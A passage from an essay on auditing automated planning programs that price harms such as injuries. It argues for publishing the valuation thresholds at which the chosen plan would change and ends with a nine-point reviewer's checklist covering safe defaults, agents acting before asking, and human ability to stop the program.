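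Publishing the switching points along with the price would improve the debate. If the company said, "We chose plan B, and we would choose plan C if we valued an injury at more than $420,000," drivers would know exactly what they had to establish. A company that won't publish these numbers could show them to representatives of the drivers and residents. A public body has less excuse for keeping them private, because the people it affects usually can't go elsewhere.

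### A reviewer's checklist

1. Calculate the switching points, and write down who disagrees across one of them.
2. For each factor, score two plans that differ only in that factor, and check that the difference matches its price.
3. Go through the twenty top-ranked plans with someone from each group affected.
4. Find out what the program does by default when it is unsure, and whether that is safe.
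5. Give an agent some ambiguous instructions and count how often it acts before asking.
6. Name the person who can change the objective or stop the program, and check that this person looks at the results often enough to catch a bad change early.
7. Make sure the company measures something for each group that the program does not optimise.
8. Read the complaints and successful appeals that fit no factor on the list.
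9. Ask which of the people affected have seen the prices, and what happened when they objected.
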